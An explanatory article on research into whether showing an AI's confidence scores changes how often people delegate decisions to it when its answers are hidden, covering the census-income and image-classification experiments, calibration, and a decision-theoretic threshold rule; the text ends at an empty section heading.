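# Why showing an AI's confidence can lead people to delegate more decisions to it, even when its answers are hidden

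## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI without seeing its answer?

Hidden-answer delegation, which researchers often call blind delegation, means choosing to let an AI system decide a case before seeing what it would decide. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave participants this choice using US census records. A participant sees a table of eight facts about a stranger, including that he is 50, is married, works 40 hours a week for a private employer and holds an executive or managerial job. She enters her judgment of whether he earns more than $50,000 a year. Next, she sees a message to the effect that the model is right 9 times out of 10 on people like this one, but she does not see its prediction. She then chooses whether her answer or the model's will count, and she gains 5 cents if the chosen answer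 is right and loses 2 cents if it is wrong.

If she picks the model's answer, she has delegated the case. If the screen also showed "above $50,000", she could compare that answer with her own, notice a disagreement, and check the table for what she had missed. That would be advice-taking, in which a person sees the AI's answer before deciding whether to adopt it. With the answer hidden, she cannot tell whether delegating the case changes anything. Suppose the model is right on 90% of such cases, she is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their answers then match 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so delegating makes no difference in about two out of three cases.

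Most experiments on people working with AI are about taking its advice. In a typical one, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and then made a final decision. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) systematically reviewed 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023. Among 131 sequences of interaction, the AI's answer appeared at the start in 67 and after the person's first guess in 28. Nine allowed delegation, and in some of those the AI assigned cases to the person. The evidence on hidden answers therefore comes from fairly few studies.

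Researchers also disagree about what "delegation" means. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use it for accepting an answer that the user can already see, and contrast it with consultation, where the user takes ideas from an AI but keeps the final decision. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish letting an AI act "without knowing its output" from deciding what to do with a suggestion after reading it. This second distinction is the relevant one when answers are hidden.

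### Where the answer is out of sight

Outside the laboratory, people often have to decide whether to delegate before the AI has produced an answer. An investor, for example, may put part of her money under an AI's management for trades it will make later. Or the system may be slow, so somebody must assign the case before the answer is ready. Zhang and colleagues mention both situations as reasons to study the problem.

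In a trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. Before a question began, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. An active agent could buzz in and answer for the team, earning 10 points if it was right and losing 5 if it interrupted the question with a wrong answer. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent buzzed in and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and someone immediately asked to mute the agent. The choice to mute loosely resembles the one in the census task, because players had to decide who would answer without knowing what the answer would be. However, muting settled many future questions at once, and players had no confidence score for the next question.

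AI agents that carry out whole tasks have made such choices more common. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) calls handing a task to an agent "a different act from taking advice" because the agent may also plan and act on the user's behalf. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a research workflow in which a person specifies the steps, agents and software tools execute them with no human involved, and the person then checks some of the output. How much freedom users give an agent depends partly on their experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its steps in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they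 were still supervising it even though they approved fewer steps in advance. In the census task, participants cannot intervene after they delegate.

### Confidence scores and calibration

The "9 out of 10" in the census task is a confidence score, the AI's stated probability that its answer to this case is correct. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, produces this score in the same calculation as its answer. It computes a number for each category, such as 0.9 for "above $50,000" and 0.1 for "below", and the numbers add up to 1. The answer is the category with the highest number, which is also the confidence score.

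These numbers resemble probabilities because of the way developers train the program. One common training rule, the logarithmic loss, uses past cases whose true category is known. The penalty for each case is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the true category. The penalty is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.51 when it is 0.6, and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The average penalty is lowest when the probability the model assigns to each category matches how often that category occurs among similar cases.

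A model's stated confidence may not match its actual accuracy. When the two match, the model is calibrated, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model gives 100 cases a score of 90% and another 100 a score of 60%. If it is calibrated, it gets about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right, or about 150 in all. If it gets only 70 and 55 right, it is overconfident, and a person who relies on its scores will hand over cases expecting more correct answers than they get. Zhang and colleagues found that their own models' probabilities matched the outcomes very well. They add that some kinds of model, such as support vector machines, need a correction step before their scores can be read as probabilities.

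Confidence scores help people choose which cases to hand over only if they vary from case to case and are higher where the model is more accurate. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 75% of all cases right and reports 75% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help people choose between cases.

### Confidence in an outcome and confidence in an answer

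To keep an AI's answer hidden from people deciding whether to delegate to it, a confidence display must show how likely the answer is to be right, rather than how likely a particular outcome is. Suppose a model has to guess whether a face-down card is red or black. The message "It is 70% likely that the card is red" reveals the model's answer, since a model with that estimate will answer "red". The message "It is 70% likely that my answer is right" could come from a model that puts red at 70% or at 30%, so it shows how strong the prediction is without revealing the colour. If *p* is the model's probability for red, the first message displays *p* and the second displays the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Confidence in the answer to a two-way question therefore never falls below 50%, though with four suits to choose from it could be as low as 25%.

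The census task gives participants numbers about both the case and the model. Each fact in the table has a "chance" figure beside it. A 5 next to the managerial job, for example, means that 5 out of 10 people with such jobs earned more than $50,000. The participant can use this figure to form her own judgment about the person's income. The message that the model is right 9 times out of 10 can only help her decide whether to hand over the case. Other information about a model can easily reveal its hidden answer. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations that used bars to show how far each fact pushed the prediction up or down. They had to leave the prediction visible because anybody could have worked it out by adding up the bars.

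Even a confidence score shown alone may reveal a little about the hidden answer. If nearly all of a model's confident predictions are "below $50,000", a practised user can guess that a score of 9 out of 10 goes with that answer. But the guess depends on the user's knowledge of the mix of cases, which the score does not contain.

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, which Biswas and colleagues define as a user's confidence that a system will perform as intended, while reliance is the act of letting the system's output determine the outcome. One can occur without the other. A loan officer may trust a model but still decide a file herself because she will have to answer for the result, while a colleague who doubts the model may hand the file over because it is late and forty more are waiting. Experiments on delegation mostly observe reliance, but some authors report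 it as trust. Zhang and colleagues count how often participants choose the model's answer and call this a measure of trust, because what people say about their own trust may not reliably predict what they do.

Overreliance means relying on the AI in cases where one's own judgment would have been better. The comparison is essential because a person who would also have got the case wrong loses nothing by handing it to a model that errs.

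Underreliance means keeping a decision, or overriding the AI, when the AI would have done better. Gor and colleagues found both errors in the trivia tournament when they compared each team's muting decisions with the best possible choices in hindsight. About 73% of muting decisions came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. One strong team instead muted its agents so aggressively that it missed points they could have won.

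Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A person who cannot see the AI's answer cannot defer to it in this way, but she could still hand over a case she has barely examined because the confidence score beside it is high.

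### Learning where an AI errs

To study such choices, experimenters need a task in which people learn where an AI errs and decide case by case when to rely on it. The design comes from two 2019 papers by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy* and its companion, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Zhang and colleagues modelled their hidden-answer condition on this group's work.

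Players in Bansal's game worked at an imaginary assembly line, labelling objects as defective or not. An AI named Marvin recommended a label for each object. A player could accept it, which paid 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always produced the correct label but paid nothing. The experimenters had generated the true labels at random so that nobody could learn to judge the objects. A player could see Marvin's recommendation but had no way to check it, so she was in much the same position as if it had been hidden. She could learn only what the experimenters call the error boundary, which separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong.

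If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. In the companion paper's experiments, Marvin started out right exactly 80% of the time. Accepting everything and computing everything both earned nothing on average, so a player could come out ahead only by recognizing when Marvin was more likely to be right.

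People did learn this, but slowly. Bansal and colleagues describe one player in a game where Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her wrong decisions in about the first 45 rounds, before she realised that colour was irrelevant. In a noisier version, where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, the share of players who chose well stayed close to half. When Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin midway with a more accurate version that failed on different objects, players did worse than those whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn the new boundary.

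A calibrated confidence score would spare people most of this work. A player who saw 95% next to one object and 55% next to another would know immediately which was above the 80% line, without losing any money to find out. But the score doesn't help people answer the question itself. A participant who reads that the model is right 9 times out of 10 learns nothing new about the man in the table, so she has no new reason to change her answer about his income. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that people hand over more cases when this kind of score is shown.

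## How much does showing the AI's confidence raise delegation?

Two experiments have compared people who saw an AI's confidence score with people who did not, while its answer stayed hidden. In the larger one, with 560 participants, showing the score raised the share of cases people delegated from 19.5% to 25.0%. When participants also learned after each choice whether the AI had been right, the increase was about twice as large, from 17.5% to 29.2%. In the earlier experiment, the census task of Zhang and colleagues with 72 participants, the increase came mostly from cases where the model was more than 80% confident.

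Delegating more did not reliably improve decisions. In the census task, participants' final answers were no more accurate with the confidence score than without it. In the larger experiment, the score clearly helped people delegate the right cases only when they also got feedback.

### The census task

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They varied whether people saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model could use marital status, the most informative fact in the table. This made eight groups of nine people. Half the participants, 36 people, could not see the model's predictions, and 18 of them saw its confidence.

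All participants began with 20 practice cases. After each guess, they saw the person's real income category and the model's prediction, even if the predictions would be hidden later. At the end of practice, they learned how accurate they and the model had been on the last ten cases. This gave them all a rough idea of the model's overall accuracy, and the confidence score added information about particular cases.

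Participants then went through the 40 cases that counted, and after each choice a message told them whether they and the model had been right. Zhang and colleagues divided the model's confidence scores, which ran from 50% to 100%, into five ten-point bands and drew eight cases from each, because a random draw would have produced fewer of the low-confidence cases they wanted to study. This even mix lowered the model's accuracy from about 84% on ordinary records to 75%, which is about what a calibrated model should get when its scores are spread evenly over that range.

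People who saw the score chose the model's answer more often. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). This test combines the hidden-answer and visible-answer groups, so it compares 36 people who saw the score with 36 who didn't. The rise, estimated from the test statistic (F = 4.64), is about half a standard deviation, or half the typical spread between participants in the same group. But the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly a full standard deviation.

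The pattern across the five confidence bands is much clearer (p < .001). Above 80% confidence, people who saw the score chose the model considerably more often than those who didn't. Between 50% and 80% the two groups behaved similarly, though below 60% those with the score seemed to choose the model slightly less. Participants without the score chose the model at about the same rate in every band (p = .126), even though they had seen feedback on every case and a calibrated model would be right on about 55% of cases in the lowest band and 95% in the highest. Players in Bansal's assembly-line game were also slow to learn where their AI failed, although its failures followed a much simpler pattern.

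The rise came from the confident cases, so its overall size depends on how many there are. In this experiment, the AI's confidence was above 80% in 16 of the 40 cases. On ordinary census records the model is right 84% of the time, so its average confidence must also be about 84%, and more of its scores would probably be in the range where people respond. The same reaction to the score would then raise delegation more overall. If an AI were seldom sure of its answers, delegation could rise very little or even fall.

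### Why accuracy stayed the same

Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Their average bonus was $1.16, which matches 28 right and 12 wrong final answers (28 × 5 − 12 × 2 = 116 cents), or about 70% accuracy. Choosing the model every time would have given them about 30 right answers and $1.30. Seeing the confidence score did not significantly change accuracy.

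Zhang and colleagues had expected an improvement and call the result "puzzling". They attribute it to the same cases being hard for both people and the model. They had hoped that a low confidence score would prompt people to use their own judgment where it was better. But participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, even the lowest, so they gained nothing by keeping the low-confidence cases. In the high-confidence bands, participants already mostly agreed with the model, so delegating a case rarely changed the final answer.

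On this account, a confidence score should help more when the person knows things the model does not. The experimenters tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from the model in half the groups and telling participants about it. But the restricted model was still 83% accurate on ordinary records, and people chose it about as often as the full one (p = .792).

The experiment was also too small to detect a realistic improvement in accuracy. Suppose that when the model's confidence is above 80%, it is right ten percentage points more often than the participant, and that seeing the score leads her to delegate four more of those 16 cases. She would then get 0.4 more answers right out of 40, a gain of one percentage point. With 36 people in each group answering 40 questions each, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.7 points, so the extra delegation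 may have helped slightly without producing a detectable difference.

### Did hiding the answer make a difference?

The finding about hidden answers comes from Zhang and colleagues, who conclude that high confidence scores encouraged people to delegate to the AI "even without seeing its predictions". Their comparison is unusual because, as Gor and colleagues point out, few studies measure both delegation and the use of visible advice. However, the conclusion depends on not finding a difference between the hidden-answer and visible-answer conditions.

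The pattern across the five bands showed no sign of differing between hidden and visible answers (p = .899). This is reasonable evidence that the patterns were similar, since each participant saw all five bands and so served as their own comparison. The evidence that the overall rise in delegation was similar is weaker, because the estimated difference in the rise between the two conditions has twice the standard error of the rise itself. If showing the score had raised delegation in only one condition, with the same average effect, the experiment would have missed the difference almost half the time. The hidden-answer groups were also too small to settle the matter alone. With 18 people in each group, a true effect of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about three times in ten.

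Zhang and colleagues also measured delegation differently in the two conditions. When the model's answers were hidden, they calculated how often participants chose the model across all cases. When the answers were visible, they included only cases where the participant and the model disagreed, because the program automatically submitted any answer they shared. The percentages are comparable only if people who can't see the model's answer delegate as often when their own answer matches it as when it differs. That is unlikely, because people who feel unsure of their answers are more likely to be wrong, and so more likely both to disagree with the model and to want its help.

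The visible-answer measure also uses very few choices in the most confident band. If a participant is right on 85% of those cases, the model is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 1.5 of the eight cases in that band. Some participants would have no disagreements there.

A second measure in the same experiment, the share of all 40 cases in which the final answer matched the model's, avoids the difference in denominators. The gap between high-confidence and low-confidence cases again widened when people saw the score (p = .005), and hiding the answer again made no detectable difference (p = .857). However, this measure also counts as agreement cases in which participants kept their own answer and happened to match a model they never consulted.

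### The larger experiment

The second experiment had far more people and let the researchers separate the effect of the score from the effect of feedback. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues presented an early version, *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI* (2022), at a conference in Copenhagen, and published the full account, *Enhancing AI Use*, in the journal *Information Systems Research*. Both papers describe 560 participants and the same design, so they should count as one experiment.

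For each of 100 images, participants first classified the image themselves and then decided whether to delegate it to an AI. Some saw the AI's confidence score, which the researchers call certainty, before deciding. Some received outcome feedback afterwards, meaning they learned whether the AI had been right. The four groups received the score, the feedback, both or neither.

The average for each group can be calculated from a linear model in the supplement to *Enhancing AI Use*. People who saw neither the AI's confidence score nor feedback delegated 19.5% of images. In the model, showing the score adds 5.5 percentage points and giving feedback subtracts 2.0. For people who had both, the model adds a further 6.2 points, which gives 19.5 + 5.5 − 2.0 + 6.2 = 29.2%. Group averages for delegation effectiveness can be calculated the same way. Taudien and colleagues score delegation effectiveness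 as yes or no for each image and use it to measure how well people exploit the different strengths of human and AI.

| What participants saw | Delegation frequency | Delegation effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| Confidence score only | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Outcome feedback only | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

Showing the confidence score led people to hand over five or six more images out of 100 when they got no feedback, and about 12 more when they did. These are relative increases of 28% and 67%, which sound large because people delegated so little to begin with. Even participants who got both the score and feedback kept about seven images in ten.

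Delegation also varied widely between people and between images. The main analysis in the supplement is a mixed model, which accounts for each person's and each image's own tendency towards delegation. For a typical person and image, the model estimates the chance of delegation at only about 11% with neither kind of information and 16% with the score. The group averages are higher because some people or some images had especially high rates of delegation. Which of the four groups a participant was in explains only about 1% of the variation in individual choices.

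The mixed model also gives a better measure of statistical uncertainty. The linear model treats the 56,000 choices as if each came from a different person, but 560 people made 100 choices each, so its estimates look more precise than they are. In the mixed model, showing the score alone raised the odds of delegation (the ratio of images delegated to images kept) by about 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 131%. The evidence that the score raises delegation without feedback is therefore decent, but the size of the rise is quite uncertain.

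For people who received feedback, seeing the AI's confidence score nearly tripled the odds of delegating. The supplement gives less certain evidence that the score had a larger effect with feedback than without it. When Taudien and colleagues recalculated their standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole participants, the difference in the score's effect on delegation frequency narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold, but the difference in its effect on effectiveness met it.

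### More delegation or better delegation?

Showing the score alone had no clear effect on effectiveness. The estimated odds were about 27% higher than in the group shown neither kind of information, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The same difference is highly significant in the linear model, but that result is misleading because the model ignores that the choices came from the same people. With both kinds of information, the odds were 46% higher than with neither, a significant difference.

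*Enhancing AI Use* concludes in its abstract that either kind of information alone had no effect, or even a negative one, on the combined performance of human and AI, while the two together improved it. The score alone did make people delegate more, but the extra delegation brought no clear benefit.

It is also unclear what "more effective" means. The effectiveness measure covers all 56,000 choices, including the images people kept. Its low values suggest that it counts a choice as effective only when someone delegated an image and this helped. If so, dividing effectiveness by delegation frequency gives the share of delegated images on which delegation helped. That share is 35% with neither the score nor feedback, 34% with the score alone, 34% with feedback alone and 33% with both.

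On this reading, people with both kinds of information benefited more because they delegated more images, and their choices were about as good as before. That would still be an achievement, since people who delegate more might be expected to run out of good candidates. But it is less than the phrase "more effective delegation" suggests. If the score had helped people pick the right images, the share of good choices should have risen.

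The score also appears to have made people more selective in one respect. On a separate measure of trust calibration, reported in the supplement, the score alone nearly doubled the odds of a favourable result. This resembles the census task, where people matched their delegation to the model's confidence but were no more accurate as a result. People can respond sensibly to an AI's confidence and still gain little, because the score contains no information about whether they would have got the case right themselves.

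### An increase the researchers had not predicted

Before the experiment, Taudien and colleagues registered a prediction that showing the score without feedback would reduce trust in the AI, which they measured by how often people delegated. Instead, people delegated more often. The researchers had also predicted that the score alone would make delegation less effective, but they found no support for this. The predicted fall in delegation was plausible, because people in the census task seemed to choose the model slightly less when they could see that its confidence was below 60%. An AI that was often unsure might therefore lead people to delegate less.

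The failed prediction makes the finding somewhat more credible, since the researchers were not looking for this result. Their prediction about feedback alone was correct, as feedback lowered both the frequency and the effectiveness of delegation. For the two together, the registered prediction was that they would improve the calibration of trust. In the journal article, the researchers changed this to a prediction about delegation frequency, explaining that frequency had always been the registered measure and that the data support both versions. However, predicting that people will delegate more is different from predicting that they will delegate in the right places.

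The supplement also compares the first 50 images with the second 50. Without feedback, showing the score multiplied the odds of delegation by about 1.71 in the first half and 1.46 in the second. With feedback, it multiplied them by about 2.6 and then 3.2. Taudien and colleagues suggest that the combination works better over time because people learn how the AI behaves, as the score sets an expectation for each image and the feedback confirms or contradicts it. Someone who has seen the AI succeed whenever its confidence was high has a reason to believe the next high score.

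This is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. The extra effect of combining the two was significant only in the second half, but the estimates for the two halves are only a little more than one standard error apart, so the apparent growth could easily be due to chance. The score already had a strong effect on delegation within the first 50 images, even among people who got no feedback and so could not check whether it was accurate.

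Participants who rated the AI as more reliable and dependable delegated more, while those who said they liked to be in control delegated less. Once the researchers adjusted for these attitudes and for demographic differences, the increase in the odds of delegating from showing the score alone fell from 57% to 46%. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because participants were rating the AI they had used in the task, and seeing its scores could have changed their ratings.

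### What feedback changes

In the census task, all participants learned after each case whether the model had been right, including those who saw no confidence score. The closest comparison in the larger experiment is therefore between feedback alone and feedback with the score, where adding the score raised delegation by 11.7 percentage points. The census task provides no evidence on how a score affects people who never find out how the AI performed.

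Many real decisions are like this. A lender who hands over a loan application may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays, and if the model recommends refusal, she will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. The 5.5-point rise is the better guide for such cases, and it came without a clear improvement in effectiveness.

The experiments still disagree about performance. With feedback, the score left accuracy unchanged in the census task, whereas Taudien and colleagues report that people with both kinds of information performed better together with the AI. Sample size could explain the difference, since the larger experiment had nearly eight times as many people and two and a half times as many cases per person. The tasks may also have differed in how much people could contribute. Census participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so choosing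 more carefully which cases to delegate could do little to improve their results.

In both main experiments, participants answered each case themselves before choosing whether to delegate it. Delegating saved them no work, so they cannot have delegated more because a high score gave them an excuse to skip the task. Taudien and colleagues changed the order in one of two follow-up experiments, showing people the score before they classified the image.

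### Confidence scores beside a visible answer

The results are less consistent when people can see what the AI recommends. In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an explanation would have the same effect as a confidence score. They showed nine new participants the model's prediction with explanatory bars, and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. The confidence score made people more willing to switch to the model's answer (p = .011), but the explanation made little difference compared with no extra information (p = .66). Adding detail about the model was therefore not enough on its own to make people rely on it more, though the groups were tiny and the confidence result reuses data from the first experiment.

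Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, found that showing an AI's confidence can either raise or lower people's reliance on it. They asked 135 people to name the object in each of 192 pictures distorted by visual noise, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. About half saw only the AI's top choice. The others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, darker where the AI was more confident. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, one worse than people at the task, one about as good and one better.

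Showing confidence increased reliance most on the weakest AI. It raised the odds that people would change their first answer by 56% with the weakest AI and by 41% with the middle one, but lowered them by 30% with the best. The odds of a correct final answer fell by 23% with the weakest AI and rose by 14% with the best, with no significant change for the middle one. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the weakest AI's poorly calibrated scores misled people, but they could not separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy.

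For the best AI, they suggest that people who don't see scores rely on how good it usually is, and so defer to it even when they are confident themselves. Scores let them notice when the AI is unsure and keep their own answer. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes a similar shift in participants who saw an AI's confidence beside its suggestion. They showed less overreliance but more underreliance, and their overall performance did not directly improve.

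These findings do not fully apply when the AI's answers are hidden. The shaded display showed the AI's second and third choices as well as its confidence, and a participant might have switched because one of those choices looked right to her. When the answer is hidden, she can use the score only to judge how well the AI is likely to do. How much people already rely on the AI may also matter. People who follow most of a good AI's advice can cut back a lot, while participants in the larger hidden-answer experiment were delegating only one image in five before they saw any scores.

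## Could delegating more be the rational response?

Delegating more can be rational for people who would otherwise decide most cases themselves. Suppose someone thinks she is right more often than the AI, so she decides every case herself. With a calibrated confidence score, she can identify the cases where the AI is likely to do better than she would, and she should delegate those. Someone who would otherwise delegate everything can use the same score to identify which cases to keep. Whether scores should raise or lower delegation therefore depends on how much people delegate before they see any.

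### A rule for handing over a case

Let *s* be a person's self-confidence, her estimate of how likely she is to be right, and let *c* be the AI's chance of being right on the same case. If only accuracy matters, she should delegate when *c* is greater than *s*. In the census task, payment depends only on whether the final answer is right. An answer with a chance *p* of being right earns 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 cents on average, whoever gave it, so the answer more likely to be right earns more on average.

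Many people also value deciding for themselves. If *k* is the extra accuracy an AI must offer before a person will give up control, she delegates when

*c* > *s* + *k*.

Participants in a 2026 negotiation study preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, despite the economic gains from letting it negotiate. One explained, "I still have full control". *Choose Your Agent*, the paper reporting the study, interprets this preference as a control premium, but the interpretation is post hoc, and some participants simply distrusted AI. People's choices alone don't show how much of their threshold for delegating comes from confidence in themselves and how much from wanting control. Someone who believes she is right 70% of the time and wants a 10-point advantage before giving up control makes the same choices as someone who believes she is right 80% of the time and doesn't mind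 giving it up.

The premium is negative when delegating saves work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can always complete a task herself with effort, or pay an AI a smaller fee to attempt it. If success is worth *r*, her effort is worth *e*, the fee is *f* and the AI succeeds with probability *c*, doing the task herself yields *r* − *e*, while delegating yields *cr* − *f* on average. She should delegate when *c* is above 1 − (*e* − *f*)/*r*. With success worth $100, effort worth $40 and a fee of $10, she should delegate to an AI that succeeds just over 70% of the time, even though she would always succeed on her own. In the two experiments on hidden answers, delegating saved no effort.

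Engineers use the same rule to decide when a machine should answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case rather than classify it. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states it as a theorem: the system should abstain when its expected loss is at least as large as the loss from abstaining. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the system's expected loss is 1 − *c*. If a rejected case goes to a person, the loss from abstaining is her chance of error minus the value she puts on control, or 1 − *s* − *k*. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − *c* ≥ 1 − *s* − *k*, or *c* ≤ *s* + *k*. So a person who follows the threshold rule delegates exactly the cases that the machine would answer under Chow's rule.

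Chow's rule can lead to the right choice even when the probabilities aren't known exactly, although *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that it is optimal only when they are, which never happens in practice. An error in a confidence score changes a person's choice only if it moves the score across her threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

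### Why the starting rate decides the direction

A person needs to know *c* for each case to apply the rule case by case. Without a display, she knows at best the AI's average accuracy, so she compares the same average with the same *s* + *k* every time and delegates either every case or none.

In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) formally model people who hand decisions to an AI without reviewing what it chooses. In the model, a person has to make the same choice about delegating in all cases that look alike to her. For example, a driver deciding whether to let the car drive itself may not know about a hidden driveway ahead, so she makes the same choice on that road as on others that look like it. Greenwood and colleagues note that this can cause both too much and too little delegation among cases that look alike. Some overreliance and underreliance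 can therefore come from missing information, even when people reason correctly.

A calibrated score lets the person decide case by case rather than for the whole category, delegating only when *c* exceeds her threshold, *s* + *k*. If that threshold is above the AI's average accuracy, she delegated nothing before seeing scores, so showing them can only increase delegation, or leave it at zero if no score is high enough. If the threshold is below the average, she delegated everything, so showing scores can only reduce delegation or leave it unchanged.

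Suppose the AI's confidence matches its accuracy and is 55, 65, 75, 85 or 95%, equally often, so its average accuracy is 75%. Suppose also that two people place no extra value on keeping control. Person A believes she is right 80% of the time, so without scores she keeps every case. With scores, she delegates the cases at 85% and 95%. Person B believes she is right 70% of the time, so without scores she delegates every case. With scores, she keeps the cases at 55% and 65%.

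| | Person A (believes 80%) | Person B (believes 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases delegated | 0% → 40% | 100% → 60% |
| Accuracy if she is really right on 65% of cases at every score | 65% → 75% | 75% → 77% |
| Accuracy if she also does worse where the AI is less sure | 65% → 70.8% | 75% → 73% |

People rarely delegate everything or nothing, partly because they feel surer about some cases than others. Suppose a person's threshold is 70% on a fifth of cases, 80% on two fifths and 90% on two fifths, and is unrelated to the AI's scores. Without scores, she delegates only the first group, or 20% of cases. With scores, she delegates three fifths of the first group, two fifths of the second and one fifth of the third, or 36% of all cases. More generally, suppose her thresholds cluster symmetrically around a middle value and the scores spread evenly around their average. Showing the scores then raises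 her delegation rate if it was below half and lowers it if it was above half.

Biswas and colleagues found that people who could see the AI's answers delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were sure of themselves, which fits both sides of the rule.

### When a rational response lowers accuracy

The accuracy figures in the table depend on how often A and B are right. Suppose first that both are right on 65% of cases, whatever the AI's score. Person A gains 10 points, because she hands over the cases where the AI is far better. Person B gains only 2 points. She takes back the 55% cases, which make up one fifth of the total, and is 10 points more accurate than the AI on them. On the 65% cases, it makes no difference who answers.

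But cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. In the census task, Zhang and colleagues found that participants were less accurate than the model, but by a smaller margin when it was unsure. Suppose A and B follow that pattern and are right on 52, 58, 64, 72 and 79% of cases as the AI's score rises from 55 to 95%. They are still right 65% of the time on average. Person A again gains from seeing the scores, but person B now loses. She takes back the 55% and 65% cases and gets 52% and 58% of them right, respectively, so her overall accuracy falls from 75% to 73%.

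This may seem to contradict a well-known theorem, which implies that free information cannot make a decision worse in expectation. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces an earlier version to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher. In one of her examples, a card drawn from a full pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Someone who then notices a mark on its back, and knows that only one in five marked cards is a jack, queen or king, should use 1/5 instead. A confidence score is like the mark because it gives more information about a particular case than the AI's average accuracy does.

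The proof compares choosing one action for all cases with choosing the best action after each possible message. A person who gets the message could still choose the same action every time, so she can't expect to do worse. She expects to do better if any message would change her choice. In the example, A expects her accuracy to rise from 80% to 84%, and B expects hers to rise from 75% to 79%.

However, the theorem is about what people expect given their own beliefs. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, it also assumes that the person expects to update her beliefs properly and then choose the best action, and that looking does not change the thing she is asking about. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. Person B meets all these conditions. Her response to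 the scores is rational given what she believes, but she is wrong about her own accuracy.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, separates these two ways of judging a decision. Some information is always at least as good as none when judged by the person's own beliefs, but it can be worse than none when judged by correct beliefs, particularly for people who overreact to it. Person B in effect overreacts. As the score rises from 55% to 95%, she thinks the AI's advantage over her grows by 40 points, from −15 to +25. It actually grows by only 13 points, from 3 to 16, and is never negative. Learning that her average accuracy is 65% would not be enough. If she assumed that figure applied equally to every case, she would still decide the 55% cases herself and be right less often than the AI.

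Underreacting to the AI's confidence scores is safer. Suppose a person is right about her own accuracy but moves her estimate of the AI's accuracy only part of the way towards each score. If this partial adjustment is enough to change her choice, a full adjustment would justify the same change. She may miss some changes worth making, but she never does worse than she would with no score.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can hurt someone who follows a given rule if and only if her expected loss is not a concave function of her beliefs. If the loss is concave, the loss at an average belief is at least as large as the average of the losses at the beliefs being averaged. Person B's loss is not concave. She delegates and is wrong 25% of the time when she knows only the average score of 75%, but she is wrong 27% of the time on average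 when she sees each score.

### What a designer could do with this

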